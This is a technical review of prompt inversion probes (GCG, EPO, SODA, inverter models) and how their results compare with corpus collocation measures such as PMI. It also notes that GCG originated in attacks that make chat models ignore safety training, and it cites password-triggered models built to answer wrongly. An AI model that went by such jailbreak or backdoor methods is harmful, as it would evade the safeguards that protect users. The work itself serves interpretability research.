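# Do Prompt Inversion Probes Reveal Model Associations Beyond Corpus Collocation Statistics?

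## What is being compared, and what would count as "beyond" the corpus?

A prompt inversion probe takes a target token, which is a word or part of a word, and uses an optimisation procedure to search for the input text that makes a language model most likely to produce it. This text is the inverted prompt, which papers also call an autoprompt, an optimized prompt or an evil twin. Researchers often read it as a list of what the model associates with the target. Corpus linguists have a much older way to find a word's associations, which is to count the words that appear near it in a large body of text. If the two methods return the same associations, counting could have found them without a model. If they differ, the difference may be something the model acquired in training, or it may be an accident of the search. No published study appears to have run both methods on the same target tokens,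 so the answer has to come from work relevant to one method or the other.

### Models, tokens and neighbours

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example of "so long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The units are actually tokens, which are words or parts of words, often with a space attached. This matters for inversion because a probe of the token " girl" concerns that exact string, including the leading space, and the capitalised form may be a different token.

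Models acquire these probabilities in pre-training, where they repeatedly predict the next token in a very large training corpus. Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion adjustable parameters, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Post-training follows and includes instruction tuning, in which the model trains on hundreds of thousands of questions with answers and other instructions. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model that trains on many sentences like "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors only with male pronouns. An association in a model is so a matter of conditional probability, in this case that "he" is more likely than "she" after "The professor said that".

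In a corpus, two words are associated if they tend to occur near each other. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) counts the words that appear within four words on either side of a given word. In Wikipedia text, the words near "cherry" include "pie" 442 times, "sugar" 25 times and "computer" twice. Raw counts favour words that are common everywhere, so linguists often rank neighbours by an association measure instead, and the ranked list is the word's collocation profile. A standard measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words co-occur than they would if they were independent.

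Such profiles can distinguish words that mean nearly the same thing. Lancaster University describes a 1991 comparison of "strong" and "powerful" in press reports, where "strong" occurred with "northerly", "believer" and "currents", and "powerful" with "tool", "minority" and "weapon".

### From goldfish to " girl"

In their February 2023 post *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins applied inversion to GPT language models by analogy with feature visualisation, a technique for image classifiers. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the procedure. It starts from an image of random noise, calculates how small changes to the pixels would alter the score for the class of interest, shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. The final image shows what kind of input produces a high score.

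Rumbelow and Watkins showed such images for VGG, an image classifier. The one for "goldfish" had scales and fins but did not depict any single goldfish. They wrote, "We're seeing what VGG has learned." They argued that if the image had contained only water, the classifier's owner would know that it had learned to detect where goldfish live, and would need more training data. For language models, they replaced the class with a target token and the pixels with the tokens of a prompt. Tokens, unlike pixels, have no in-between values, so they searched the continuous vectors that represent tokens inside the model and favored vectors close to real tokens.

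Rumbelow and Watkins presented this as a new interpretability method, which is only partly right. *ContextBench* (2025) traces the idea back to 2018 work on small language models and to AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that used gradients to find trigger words. But a year after the post, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar wrote in *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) that nobody had successfully applied feature visualisation to language models. Much of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as success. Thompson and colleagues wanted prompts that read like fluent text, while Rumbelow and Watkins said they were not looking for realistic inputs.

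The 2023 post contains two interpretations of optimised inputs. In the goldfish passage, Rumbelow and Watkins treat such an input as evidence about the network. But they draw a conclusion about text from the inputs their search found for " girl", leaving the reader "to lament the state of the internet" that produced them.

The readings are compatible, since a network learns from its text, but they need different evidence. Researchers can test claims about web text by counting, but the post reports no such counts. The training corpus also differs from the internet. Rumbelow and Watkins note that the text used to train GPT models was more heavily curated than the web scrape used to build the models' vocabulary. This mismatch may also explain under-trained tokens, which are vocabulary items that rarely appeared in a model's training data.

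Counting what occurs together cannot show what a model relies on. Photographs of goldfish usually contain water, so a tally of their contents would put water near the top, but it would not show whether the classifier relies on the water or on the fins. *Feature Visualization* mainly argues for optimising an input, instead of looking through the dataset, on the grounds that optimisation separates the causes of a network's behaviour from things that merely accompany those causes. The same argument applies to words. Only some of the words that occur near "girl" in a corpus raise a given model's probability of " girl" in a given context, and a successful inversion finds a combination that does.

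This advantage comes with a drawback, which *Feature Visualization* also describes. An unconstrained search tends to produce noisy patterns that activate the network but never occur in real life. A search guided by a learned model of realistic images produces convincing pictures, but it may be unclear how much came from the network under study and how much from the other model. Parts of an inverted prompt may therefore come from the search and reflect neither the corpus nor anything the network learned.

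### Three levels of association

Suppose the search has worked properly and the association is real. Whether it goes "beyond" the corpus then depends on where it comes from.

| Level | Source of the association | Example | Beyond collocation? | Beyond the corpus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Pair counts | Two words often occur near each other | "cherry" and "pie" | No | No |
| (b) Wider regularities | Patterns in the text that pair counts miss | "devour" and "peach", where the two never meet but "eat" and "peach" do | Yes | No |
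| (c) Training effects | Random seed, architecture or training procedure | Two models with the same training text, one of which favours "lazy" and the other "diligent" in a sentence about Italians | Yes | Yes |

**Pair counts.** If an inversion probe for " pie" returns "cherry", it adds nothing to the Wikipedia table. At least some of the stereotypes in language models also match pair counts. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two benchmarks made of sentence pairs, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". For each pair, they used PMI to measure how much more strongly the subject is associated in the corpus with the stereotyped word than with its opposite. They then correlated that difference with the model's preference, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. In both of the models they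 followed, the correlation was absent before training and consistently significant from about step 2,000. This does not prove that the counts cause the preference, but anyone who finds a stereotype by inversion should rule out plain co-occurrence before offering a more interesting explanation.

**Wider regularities.** Tables of pair counts have many gaps. *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities* (Dagan, Lee and Pereira, 1999) cites a split of a million-word corpus in which 12% of the adjacent word pairs in the smaller part never occurred in the larger. If "eat a peach" and "eat a beach" are both missing, raw counts give both a probability of zero. The usual fix was to use the frequency of the second word instead, which could easily make "eat a beach" the more probable phrase.

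Dagan and colleagues used evidence from similar words instead. To estimate the probability of "peach" after "devour", such a model averages the probabilities of "peach" after "eat" and other verbs similar to "devour", giving more weight to the more similar verbs. Similarity is also calculated from counts, with verbs treated as similar when the same words tend to follow them. On *Wall Street Journal* text, the method cut perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by 20% for unseen pairs. Those pairs made up about a tenth of the test sample, so the overall reduction was 2.4%.

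Lecture notes from UMass (2017) distinguish first-order associates, which occur together, from second-order associates, which have similar neighbours. "Wrote" is a first-order associate of "book" and a second-order associate of "said". A collocation profile lists the first-order associates, but a language model can pick up both kinds.

Syntax belongs at this level as well. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order had both presumably never occurred in English, so that any statistical model would have to reject them alike. Pereira, in *Formal grammar and information theory*, tested the claim with a very small model. It sorts words into 16 hidden classes and predicts each word y from the previous word x by way of the classes c:

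p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) p(c | x)

Trained on newspaper text without any built-in grammar, this model assigned Chomsky's sentence a probability about 200,000 times that of the same words in reverse order. The classes let it generalize from common word sequences to sequences that were not in its training data.

Combinations of words are another case. "Room", "one's" and "own" don't individually point to any particular author, but together, after "the author of", they point to Virginia Woolf. A list that scores one neighbour at a time can't represent this, whereas an inverted prompt usually consists of several tokens and could in principle use it.

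Everything at this level still comes from the text. The similarity estimates of Dagan and colleagues use only co-occurrence counts, so the boundary between pair counts and wider regularities depends partly on the counting method. A link between "devour" and "peach" seems new when compared with a bare PMI list but routine when compared with a similarity-based model. A claim that an inversion went beyond collocation therefore means little without knowing which counting method it was tested against.

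**Training effects.** Language models that perfectly fitted the distribution behind their training data would all make the same predictions, as Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) point out in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. In practice, two training runs with different random seeds produce somewhat different models. A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights.

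Fehlauer and colleagues measured the difference as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, which is zero when they agree exactly. They used five seeds at each of five model sizes. Early in training the models became more similar, because all of them were mostly reproducing word frequencies. They then diverged as they began to use context, and after that the larger ones slowly became more similar again. By the end of training, agreement was high for frequent tokens and for function words such as determiners. On infrequent tokens the models agreed less at the end of training than at the start, and they diverged more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on function words. This is awkward for inversion probes because the targets of an audit are mostly nouns and adjectives. However, the largest model had only 410 million parameters, and the trend with size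 suggests that the effect is weaker in the much larger models now in use.

Seeds affect stereotypes too. Yahia and colleagues scored ten models of that same size from *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection of fifty pre-training runs. A model scores higher the more often it favours the stereotyped sentence in a pair. On one benchmark, the overall score varied by only 3.94 percentage points across seeds, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44. The larger figure probably overstates how unstable these stereotypes are in general, because a category has fewer sentence pairs than the whole benchmark, so a few changed preferences move its score further. Still, all ten models were trained on the same text, so no count of that text can explain why one scored higher than another.

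Later training stages also add some variation. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports moderate differences in cognitive-bias scores between models finetuned on the same instruction data with three different seeds, though averaging over the seeds revealed a stable pattern.

Post-training also makes "the corpus" harder to define. Instruction tuning adds new text, and someone who counted only the pre-training corpus could mistake an association from the new text for a training effect. For stereotypes, this risk looks modest, at least in the models that Yahia and colleagues tracked throughout training, whose overall scores settled early in pre-training and changed little afterwards.

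The association Rumbelow and Watkins found for " girl" could be attributed to the internet if it reflected pair counts or wider regularities in the training text, and if that text resembled the internet in that respect, but not if it appeared under one seed and vanished under the next. One inverted prompt from one model isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because the same words could have come from any of the three levels.

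## How does a search find an input that produces a chosen token?

An inversion probe needs a score that separates better prompts from worse ones. The usual score is a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the target token after the prompt. For a target token t and a prompt of n tokens, the task is to

minimise −log p(t | x₁, …, xₙ) over all choices of x₁, …, xₙ.

The loss is zero if the model gives t a probability of 100%, and about 4.6 if the probability is 1%. The formula has no term that favors prompts a person might write.

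Researchers use several variants. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, minimised the same loss for whole phrases, which averaged about eight tokens. Thompson and colleagues maximised the target's lead over the next-best token in logits, the model's raw scores before conversion to probabilities. *Intriguing properties of language models* describes a search for an "evil twin", a different prompt that produces the same distribution of outputs as a readable starting prompt. Matching a distribution is a much more demanding goal than raising the probability of one token.

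To find the best one-token prompt, a researcher can run GPT-2 once on each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary and rank them all. But the number of possible n-token prompts is the vocabulary size to the power n, which is about 2.5 billion for two tokens and 10⁴⁷ for ten. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) consider brute force impractical for anything longer than one token. Methods for finding longer prompts therefore test only a tiny fraction of the possibilities and are not guaranteed to find the best one.

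### Swapping one token at a time

The most common method is greedy coordinate search. Its best-known version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), comes from 2023 research on attacks that make chat models ignore their safety training. GCG requires access to the model's weights because it uses gradients, which are the rates at which the loss would change if numbers in the calculation changed slightly.

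Tokens are discrete, so a search cannot adjust them gradually. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) explains how GCG can still use gradients. A model normally looks up each token in a table of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside it. Multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the token's position and 0s everywhere else, gives the same result, but unlike a lookup, multiplication has a gradient. One backward pass through the model therefore estimates how the loss would change if any given vocabulary item took any given slot in the prompt.

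With the settings of Rakotonirina and colleagues, a search for the target " dog" would go like this:

1. Fill ten slots with starting tokens and calculate the loss for " dog".
2. Calculate the gradient for every vocabulary item in each slot.
3. For each slot, shortlist the 256 items whose gradients promise the largest fall in the loss. This gives 2,560 possible swaps.
4. Pick 256 of these swaps at random, run the model on each of the resulting prompts and measure the actual loss.
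5. Keep the prompt with the lowest loss and go back to step 2, for up to 50 rounds.

A full run tests at most 12,800 prompts. The search uses the gradient only to choose which swaps to test, then selects one of them based on the model's actual output.

The shortlist is less reliable than this suggests. Cardoso and colleagues examined swaps that had improved a prompt and found them spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking, although the largest improvements clustered near the top. They also tried replacement tokens to which the model assigned a high probability at that point in the prompt. Many of these helped despite ranking near the bottom by gradient, and most of those were punctuation and formatting. So a token can be missing from an inverted prompt because it was not on the shortlist, even if the model responds strongly to it.

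Thompson and colleagues note that searches that change one token at a time also get stuck easily when an important word consists of two tokens, since replacing either one alone makes the prompt worse. *ContextBench* includes an extreme case, with models built to answer science questions wrongly if the prompt contains a password. GCG recovered the password "flower" in 2.5% of cases and never recovered "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower", because half a password has no effect and so can't guide the search. With ordinary associations, part of a cue probably has some effect, but a combination like the three words that together point to Virginia Woolf is still harder for this kind of search to find than a single strong cue.

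### Letting tokens blend

The other main approach, which Rumbelow and Watkins used, lets the prompt vary continuously and converts it back into tokens at the end. They say this works only because tokens with related meanings tend to lie close together in embedding space, which they found by clustering the embeddings. But most points in the space don't correspond to any token, and Thompson and colleagues warn that rounding an optimised point to the nearest real token can lose much of the effect. Rounding may also affect how the result reads, since the nearest token could be a word related to the one that would have worked best.

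Skapars and colleagues developed a different relaxation, Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam (SODA). Each slot holds a weighted mixture of the entire vocabulary. The weights come from adjustable scores z, one for each vocabulary item:

weight of item v = exp(z_v / τ) / Σ_u exp(z_u / τ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. A small τ exaggerates differences between the scores, which pushes each mixture towards a single token. All scores start at zero, so every token starts with the same weight. At each step, SODA adjusts the scores along the gradient and shrinks them slightly towards zero. It then takes the highest-scoring token in each slot, tests the resulting prompt and stops if it succeeds. During a long search, SODA periodically clears the optimiser's record of past steps and, less often, restarts from random scores.

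Skapars and colleagues tested SODA on recovering an exact hidden input, a stricter task than an inversion probe. They used random sequences of up to ten tokens and gave the search the model's full set of next-token scores. SODA recovered 79.5% of the sequences, but only 20.0% without the shrinking and 44.2% without the resets. GCG recovered 11.8%.

An inversion probe works from only the identity of one target token. When Skapars and colleagues gave SODA only this information for inputs of up to three tokens, it recovered the original in 0.7% of cases. It often found an input that produced the token, but 98.2% of the inputs it accepted as solutions were not the original. With the full set of scores, it recovered 99.9% and accepted no wrong inputs. A single output token is therefore compatible with a great many inputs, and the search procedure helps determine which one the researcher sees.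 SODA's success at recovery is little evidence of whether it would be a better probe.

### Asking for readable prompts

One way to narrow the field is to penalise prompts that do not look like language. Thompson and colleagues maximised

f(x) + (λ/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where f(x) is the target's lead in logits. The second term is the average log probability of the prompt's own tokens, each given the ones before it, and λ sets how much this counts. At λ = 0 the search ignores fluency. A large λ favours text that the model finds predictable, even if the target becomes less likely.

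No single value of λ suits every target, so their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), uses eight values between 0.1 and 10 at once. In each round, it makes GCG-style swaps to a set of prompts and keeps the best prompt for each value. This produces prompts ranging from readable but weak to strong but garbled. The table shows part of that range for the target "dog" in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters.

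| Lead over next-best token (logits) | Probability relative to next-best token | Perplexity of prompt | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.58 | 0.2 times | 72 | "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" |
| 0.97 | 2.6 times | 91 | "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" |
| 3.24 | 26 times | 208 | "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" |
| 4.62 | 101 times | 18,840 | "canine reading", followed by fragments of words and punctuation |

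For comparison, a typical 12-token passage from Pythia's training text has a perplexity of around 40, and one standard deviation above the average is 121. The first two prompts are within the normal range, and the last is far outside it.

Someone who saw only the second prompt might conclude that the model associates dogs with startling people, but the third would suggest little more than a synonym. The penalty may not be the only cause of the difference, because Thompson and colleagues ran the search twice for each target, and the "animaux" and "canine" prompts could have come from different starting points.

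Later results conflict on how much a penalty helps. In *ContextBench*, 205 of the 715 tasks require a prompt that strongly activates a particular internal feature of a model. A separate network called a sparse autoencoder identifies these features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. EPO produced a stronger activation than GCG on 92.4% of the features. Cardoso and colleagues compared the same two methods on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and GCG did better on 63.2%.

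Much of this conflict probably comes from differences in scoring. *ContextBench* counted only prompts within a set range of fluency, which excluded most of GCG's output, while Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activation. They also let GCG develop six prompts independently, whereas EPO tends to fill its set with minor variations of one prompt. EPO is better at finding strong prompts that are also fluent, but not necessarily at finding the strongest prompt.

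Cardoso and colleagues then tested the penalty on its own by adding it to GCG at four weights, on 50 features, most of them difficult. Heavier penalties led to weaker activations. Three raters also judged, for 60 features, how clearly each prompt showed what the feature responds to, and a moderate penalty made no significant difference to their ratings. Cardoso and colleagues' own method, ADAPT, grows its starting prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, keeps several groups of prompts separate and applies most of its fluency penalty late in the search. It achieved a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the 486 features, and the raters found its prompts easier to interpret.

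These results concern internal features and may not carry over to output tokens. Cardoso and colleagues point out that attacks on a model's behaviour can succeed through several mechanisms, while a feature specifies exactly which part of the model the prompt must affect. An output token is more like a behaviour in this respect, so the search may find more strange solutions and a penalty may have a larger effect.

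Fluency does not guarantee the expected meaning either. In another group of *ContextBench* tasks, the search must change a sentence in a short story so that a different word becomes the likely continuation. In one story, economic experts assess a politician's healthcare plan, and the search had to make "rash" the likely verdict instead of "sound". EPO inserted a sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense. The result makes no sense as a story, but it is still a valid inversion of the token because the target is a string of characters with two meanings.

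*ContextBench* also introduced two variants of EPO that use a second model. One periodically uses GPT-4o to suggest new versions of the prompts. The other keeps the most effective tokens and uses another language model to rewrite most of the rest, and it beat ordinary EPO on 60% of the features. For probing associations, using a second model has the same drawback as the learned image models in *Feature Visualization*, because words in the final prompt may come from the second model.

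### Recovering text that someone wrote

Many papers use "inversion" for a different task, recovering a real prompt from the model's output. Much of this work trains a second model, an inverter, on pairs of prompts and outputs. The inverter predicts the prompt directly instead of searching for one.

In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained an inverter on two million instruction prompts. They started from T5, a general-purpose text model, and gave it the next-token probabilities that the target model produced over many steps. When tested on Llama 2 Chat with new prompts from the same collection, the inverter recovered 51% of them exactly, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. It recovered about 60% of a set of coding prompts, but only 13% of a set of conversational requests.

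An inverter of this kind learns a prior, an estimate of which prompts are plausible, from its training data. A much smaller inverter that Skapars and colleagues trained on children's stories recovered 29.4% of new inputs from the same collection, 9.9% of inputs from Reddit comments and 0.2% of random token sequences. A search alone has no prior, but a fluency penalty supplies a rough one. In SODA, the penalty raised recovery of the children's-story inputs from 95.7% to 98.1% and lowered recovery of random sequences from 79.5% to 75.3%.

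Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, object to training an inverter on natural text because its guesses would then come from the dataset, not the target model. They had the target model write a passage starting from each token in its vocabulary, then reversed the passages and trained a new model on them to predict the previous token. They then tuned the new model on 400 real prompts, so some outside influence remained. Its exact-match score was 64.8 on responses from Qwen3-0.6B Chat, a small model, and 17 on responses from Llama 2.

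High scores like these measure whether the guess matches a text that someone really typed. They do not validate inversion probes, because a probe of " dog" has no original text to match. The two methods also differ because an inverter trained on reversed text, if given only " dog", would produce the kind of text that usually comes before " dog" in the target model's writing, while a search looks for the text that makes " dog" most likely, however rarely anyone would write it.

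### Settings that change the answer

Anyone running an inversion probe has to choose the prompt's length, its starting point, the tokens it may contain, the weight of any fluency penalty and when to stop the search. Each choice can change the resulting prompt.

Rakotonirina and colleagues chose ten-token prompts because longer ones only added useless tokens and shorter ones usually failed. But their targets were whole phrases. A single token is an easier target, so a ten-token probe may well have more slots than it needs, which the search must still fill.

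The starting point matters because these methods improve whatever they begin with. Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG did better from a prompt written by a language model than from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. Runs from the same start also gave different results, because GCG randomly picks which swaps to test. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron of Pythia-12B with different random starts, and the highest activation it reached varied from 2.4 to 10.2. SODA avoids this variation at first by always starting with equal weights, but that is still a choice of starting point. A single run took Thompson and colleagues about 200 seconds on one graphics card, so researchers can reasonably be expected to report more than one.

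The allowed vocabulary has to exclude the target. Thompson and colleagues rejected every prompt that contained the letters "dog", because otherwise the search often repeated the word several times. This sensible rule also determines what counts as an association. It excludes "dogs" and "bulldog" but allows "canine", which appeared in the strongest prompts as a result.

The methods also differ in when they stop searching. When SODA has only the target token to work with, it returns the first prompt that makes that token the most likely one. EPO keeps looking for stronger prompts for 300 rounds. Rakotonirina and colleagues allowed 50 rounds and discarded every search that had not reproduced the phrase exactly by then, so their main dataset of 208 prompts covers only successful searches. An audit cannot treat the failed searches as evidence that an association is absent, because a suitable prompt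 may exist at another length, or at the same length but outside the region searched.

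## When must inversion and collocation give the same answer?

An inversion probe and a collocation profile must give the same ranking in one special case, when the model is a bigram model with probabilities taken directly from corpus counts, the prompt is one token long, and the profile ranks the words immediately before the target by PMI. A bigram model predicts each token from only the token before it. With one-token prompts, a search can try the entire vocabulary, so the search procedure doesn't affect the result.

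No real probe meets all these conditions, but the case where they all hold shows what a probe would return if the model had learned only pair counts. It also lets us work out what changes when a condition fails.

### Building a collocation profile

Psychologists used to measure word associations by asking people. In 1964 Palermo and Jenkins published the responses of a few thousand people to each of 200 words, and the most common response to "doctor" was "nurse". *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) proposed PMI as a cheaper and more objective measure that could cover tens of thousands of words. The strongest associates of "doctor" by PMI in 15 million words of Associated Press stories were "dentists", "nurses", "treating", "treat" and "hospitals".

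Anyone who builds a profile has to decide how close two words must be to count as neighbours. In the Associated Press stories, "bread" and "butter" were always exactly two words apart when they occurred near each other, as in "bread and butter", so a count of adjacent words would miss the pair. "Man" and "women" occurred in either order and at very different distances. Church and Hanks chose a window of five words as a compromise between small windows, which pick up fixed phrases, and large ones, which pick up shared topics. Manning and Schütze (1999), in the textbook chapter *Collocations*, would keep the word "collocation" for grammatically bound words in a particular order, and call looser pairs such as "plane" and "airport" associations. Most profiles contain both collocations and associations in this sense.

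Word order matters too. In 44 million words, "doctors" came before "nurses" 99 times and after it only 10 times. Church and Hanks kept the two counts separate because they found the order informative. A comparison with a next-token model must also keep them separate, because the model predicts what comes after a word.

For adjacent words, let C(x, y) be the number of times x stands immediately before y, C(x) and C(y) the number of times each word occurs, and N the total number of adjacent pairs. These counts give four measures:

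p(y | x) = C(x, y) / C(x)

p(x | y) = C(x, y) / C(y)

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))], where p(x, y) = C(x, y) / N, p(x) = C(x) / N and p(y) = C(y) / N

LMI(x, y) = C(x, y) × PMI(x, y)

The first is the share of x's occurrences that y follows, and the second is the share of y's occurrences that x precedes. A PMI of 0 means that the pair occurs as often as it would by chance, and each additional bit doubles the ratio of observed to expected frequency. Manning and Schütze report that some researchers multiply PMI by the pair's count to offset PMI's bias towards rare words. The product is local mutual information (LMI).

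To match a probe, the counts must also use the model's own tokens, without merging "nurse", "Nurse" and "nurses".

### One target, three rankings

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 pairs of adjacent words, and "nurse" is the second word in 1,000 of them. The table gives invented counts for three of the words that come before "nurse".

| Word | Occurrences | Times before "nurse" | Probability of "nurse" after the word | PMI (bits) | LMI | Share of "nurse" occurrences that the word precedes |
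|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60,000 | 240 | 0.004 | 2.0 | 480 | 0.24 |
| registered | 200 | 80 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 692 | 0.08 |
| scrub | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10.0 | 30 | 0.003 |

"Nurse" makes up 0.1% of the corpus but 0.4% of the words after "the", so "the" makes it four times as likely. The PMI is the base-2 logarithm of 4, or 2 bits. Multiplying that by the pair's count of 240 gives an LMI of 480.

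Each of the three measures ranks a different word first. "The" is the most common word before "nurse", but it is also common before thousands of other nouns. "Scrub" is followed by "nurse" every time it appears, but it appears only three times. "Registered" is fairly frequent and fairly distinctive, and someone writing a dictionary entry would probably want it first.

An inversion probe of the bigram model would return "scrub", because that prompt has a loss of 0 and no other prompt could have a lower one. The loss is 0.9 for "registered" and 5.5 for "the".

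### Why the probe agrees with PMI

The agreement follows from the definition of PMI. The probability of the pair, p(x, y), equals p(x) times p(y | x). If we substitute this into the formula, p(x) cancels:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [p(y | x) / p(y)]

log₂ p(y | x) = PMI(x, y) + log₂ p(y)

For "registered", this gives 8.644 − 9.966 = −1.322, which is the base-2 logarithm of 0.4. A probe holds the target y fixed, so log₂ p(y) is the same for every candidate. Ranking candidates by the probability they give the target therefore produces the same order as ranking them by adjacent, directional PMI.

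*Mining the Web for Synonyms* (Turney, 2001) used this simplification for a different purpose, to choose the closest synonym of a given word from four options using counts from a web search engine. Because the given word is the same for all four options, Turney dropped its probability from the PMI formula and scored each option by the probability of finding the given word near it. For "levied", the score was 0.0020 for "imposed" and less than 0.00004 for "believed", "requested" and "correlated". The method answered 74% of 80 questions from an English test correctly, while applicants to US colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5%.

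Turney had in effect inverted a table of counts, though with a window of ten words in either direction instead of adjacent pairs. The result shows that pair counts can identify "imposed" as a synonym of "levied". So if a probe of " levied" returned "imposed", that would not show that the model had learned something about the word's meaning that pair counts miss.

The identity gives the same ranking only for a fixed target. If the prompt stays the same and the outputs vary, log₂ p(y) no longer cancels, and common outputs have an advantage. This applies to Yahia and colleagues' comparison of "lazy" with "diligent", so their control for word frequency is important. Similarly, a lower loss for one target than for another does not show a stronger association, because the first target may be more common.

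### The missing prior

An inverted prompt is not the kind of text that typically comes before the target, and Bayes' rule shows what separates the two:

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

To find the typical preceding word, we have to maximise p(y | x) p(x), where p(x) is the prior, the probability of x before we know what follows it. A bare search maximises only p(y | x). In the example, "the" is 20,000 times as common as "scrub", but this has no effect on the score.

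The omission can matter even when both candidates are common. Manning and Schütze give an example from Canadian parliamentary debates, with French sentences matched to their English translations. The correct French word for "house" is "chambre", but "communes" often appears too because the House of Commons is the "Chambre des communes". "House" occurs in the translation of 87% of the sentences with "chambre" and 92% of those with "communes", so PMI ranks "communes" slightly higher. Of the occurrences of "house", 73% are matched with "chambre" and 11% with "communes". Inverting these counts for "house" would still return "communes", the wrong word.

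Leaving out the prior favors rare words most. Manning and Schütze show that if two words occur only together, their PMI is log₂ [1 / p(y)], which rises as the pair gets rarer. For a fixed target, however, every word that is always followed by "nurse" gets the same maximum score of 10.0 bits, no matter how often it occurs. A misspelling that appears only once in the corpus, before "nurse", would tie with "scrub". This may be one reason inverted prompts contain odd tokens.

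We can restore the prior gradually by ranking words by

log p(y | x) + λ log p(x).

At λ = 0 this is the bare search, and at λ = 1 it gives the same ranking as p(x | y). In the example, "scrub" comes first for λ below 0.22, "registered" for λ between 0.22 and 0.81, and "the" for λ above 0.81. Thompson and colleagues used a fluency penalty of the same form for a one-token prompt, but they scored the target by its lead in logits, so these thresholds do not apply to their probe. Besides making prompts readable, a fluency penalty can move a probe from the most distinctive cue to the most common one.

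Count-based methods have a similar correction. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* describes raising each neighbour's count to the power of 0.75 before converting it to a probability, which makes rare neighbours seem more common and so lowers their PMI. For a fixed target, this is equivalent to setting λ at 0.25, and it puts "registered" ahead of "scrub" by 0.2 bits. Researchers adopted 0.75 because it improved word embeddings on a range of tasks, so it has no special justification here.

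With the full prior, it also becomes possible to sample prompts instead of looking for a single best one. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a model to write prompts that make a target model produce a chosen string. They started from the bare objective of maximising p(y | x) and added one term for fluency and another for diversity. If q(x) is the probability that the trained model writes prompt x, and both terms have a weight of 1, the objective for one target is

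Σₓ q(x) [log p(y | x) + log p(x) − log q(x)] = log p(y) − KL(q ‖ p(x | y)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best possible q, which brings the divergence to zero, is therefore p(x | y) itself. In the "nurse" example, a model trained to this optimum would write "the" 24% of the time, "registered" 8% and "scrub" 0.3%. A bare search would return "scrub" every time.

Another way to estimate p(x | y) is to train a language model on reversed text, as Suhail and colleagues did. *LEDOM* (2025) does this with models of 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained on 435 billion tokens. Predicting text from right to left is mathematically as valid as from left to right, and two perfect models of the same text would agree through Bayes' rule, but real models may not. *BayesPrompt* (2026) points out that a backward model is trained separately and has its own attention patterns and internal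 representations. If it predicts "registered" before "nurse", this is evidence about the text it trained on, but only indirect evidence about any forward model.

### Words that are rare or missing

PMI is unreliable for small counts. Manning and Schütze took ten word pairs that each occurred only once in a set of 1,000 documents and recalculated their scores from about 23,000 documents. The PMI of "Reds survived" fell from 9.8 to 4.8 bits. Six pairs still occurred only once, so their scores remained inflated, and "Schwartz eschews" still ranked first, at 14.5 bits.

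Church and Hanks dealt with this by ignoring pairs that occurred five times or fewer. In the "nurse" example, their cutoff removes "scrub" and puts "registered" first. Manning and Schütze say that cutoffs reduce the problem but do not solve it. An inversion probe can't apply a cutoff without token counts from the training corpus, because a model's probabilities don't indicate how many observations they are based on.

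Zero counts are harder to deal with. If a word occurs in the corpus but never before "nurse", its estimated probability of leading to "nurse" is 0 and its PMI is minus infinity. If the word never occurs at all, the estimate is 0/0, which is undefined. A neural model still produces a probability because it has an embedding for every item in its vocabulary. The search could even rank an under-trained token first. That token's association with the target would go beyond the corpus counts only because there were no counts, and it could easily be an accident of the model's starting weights.

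Smoothing gives counts an answer in these cases. The usual method adds a small constant k to the count of every possible pair, so that

p(y | x) = (C(x, y) + k) / (C(x) + kV),

where V is the number of words in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin's appendix gives 0.1 to 3 as common values of k. The table applies this to the "nurse" example with a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

| k | Probability of "nurse" after "scrub" | After "registered" | After "the" | After a word that never occurs | Ranked first |
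|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.004 | undefined | scrub |
| 0.1 | 0.0006 | 0.015 | 0.0037 | 0.00002 | registered |
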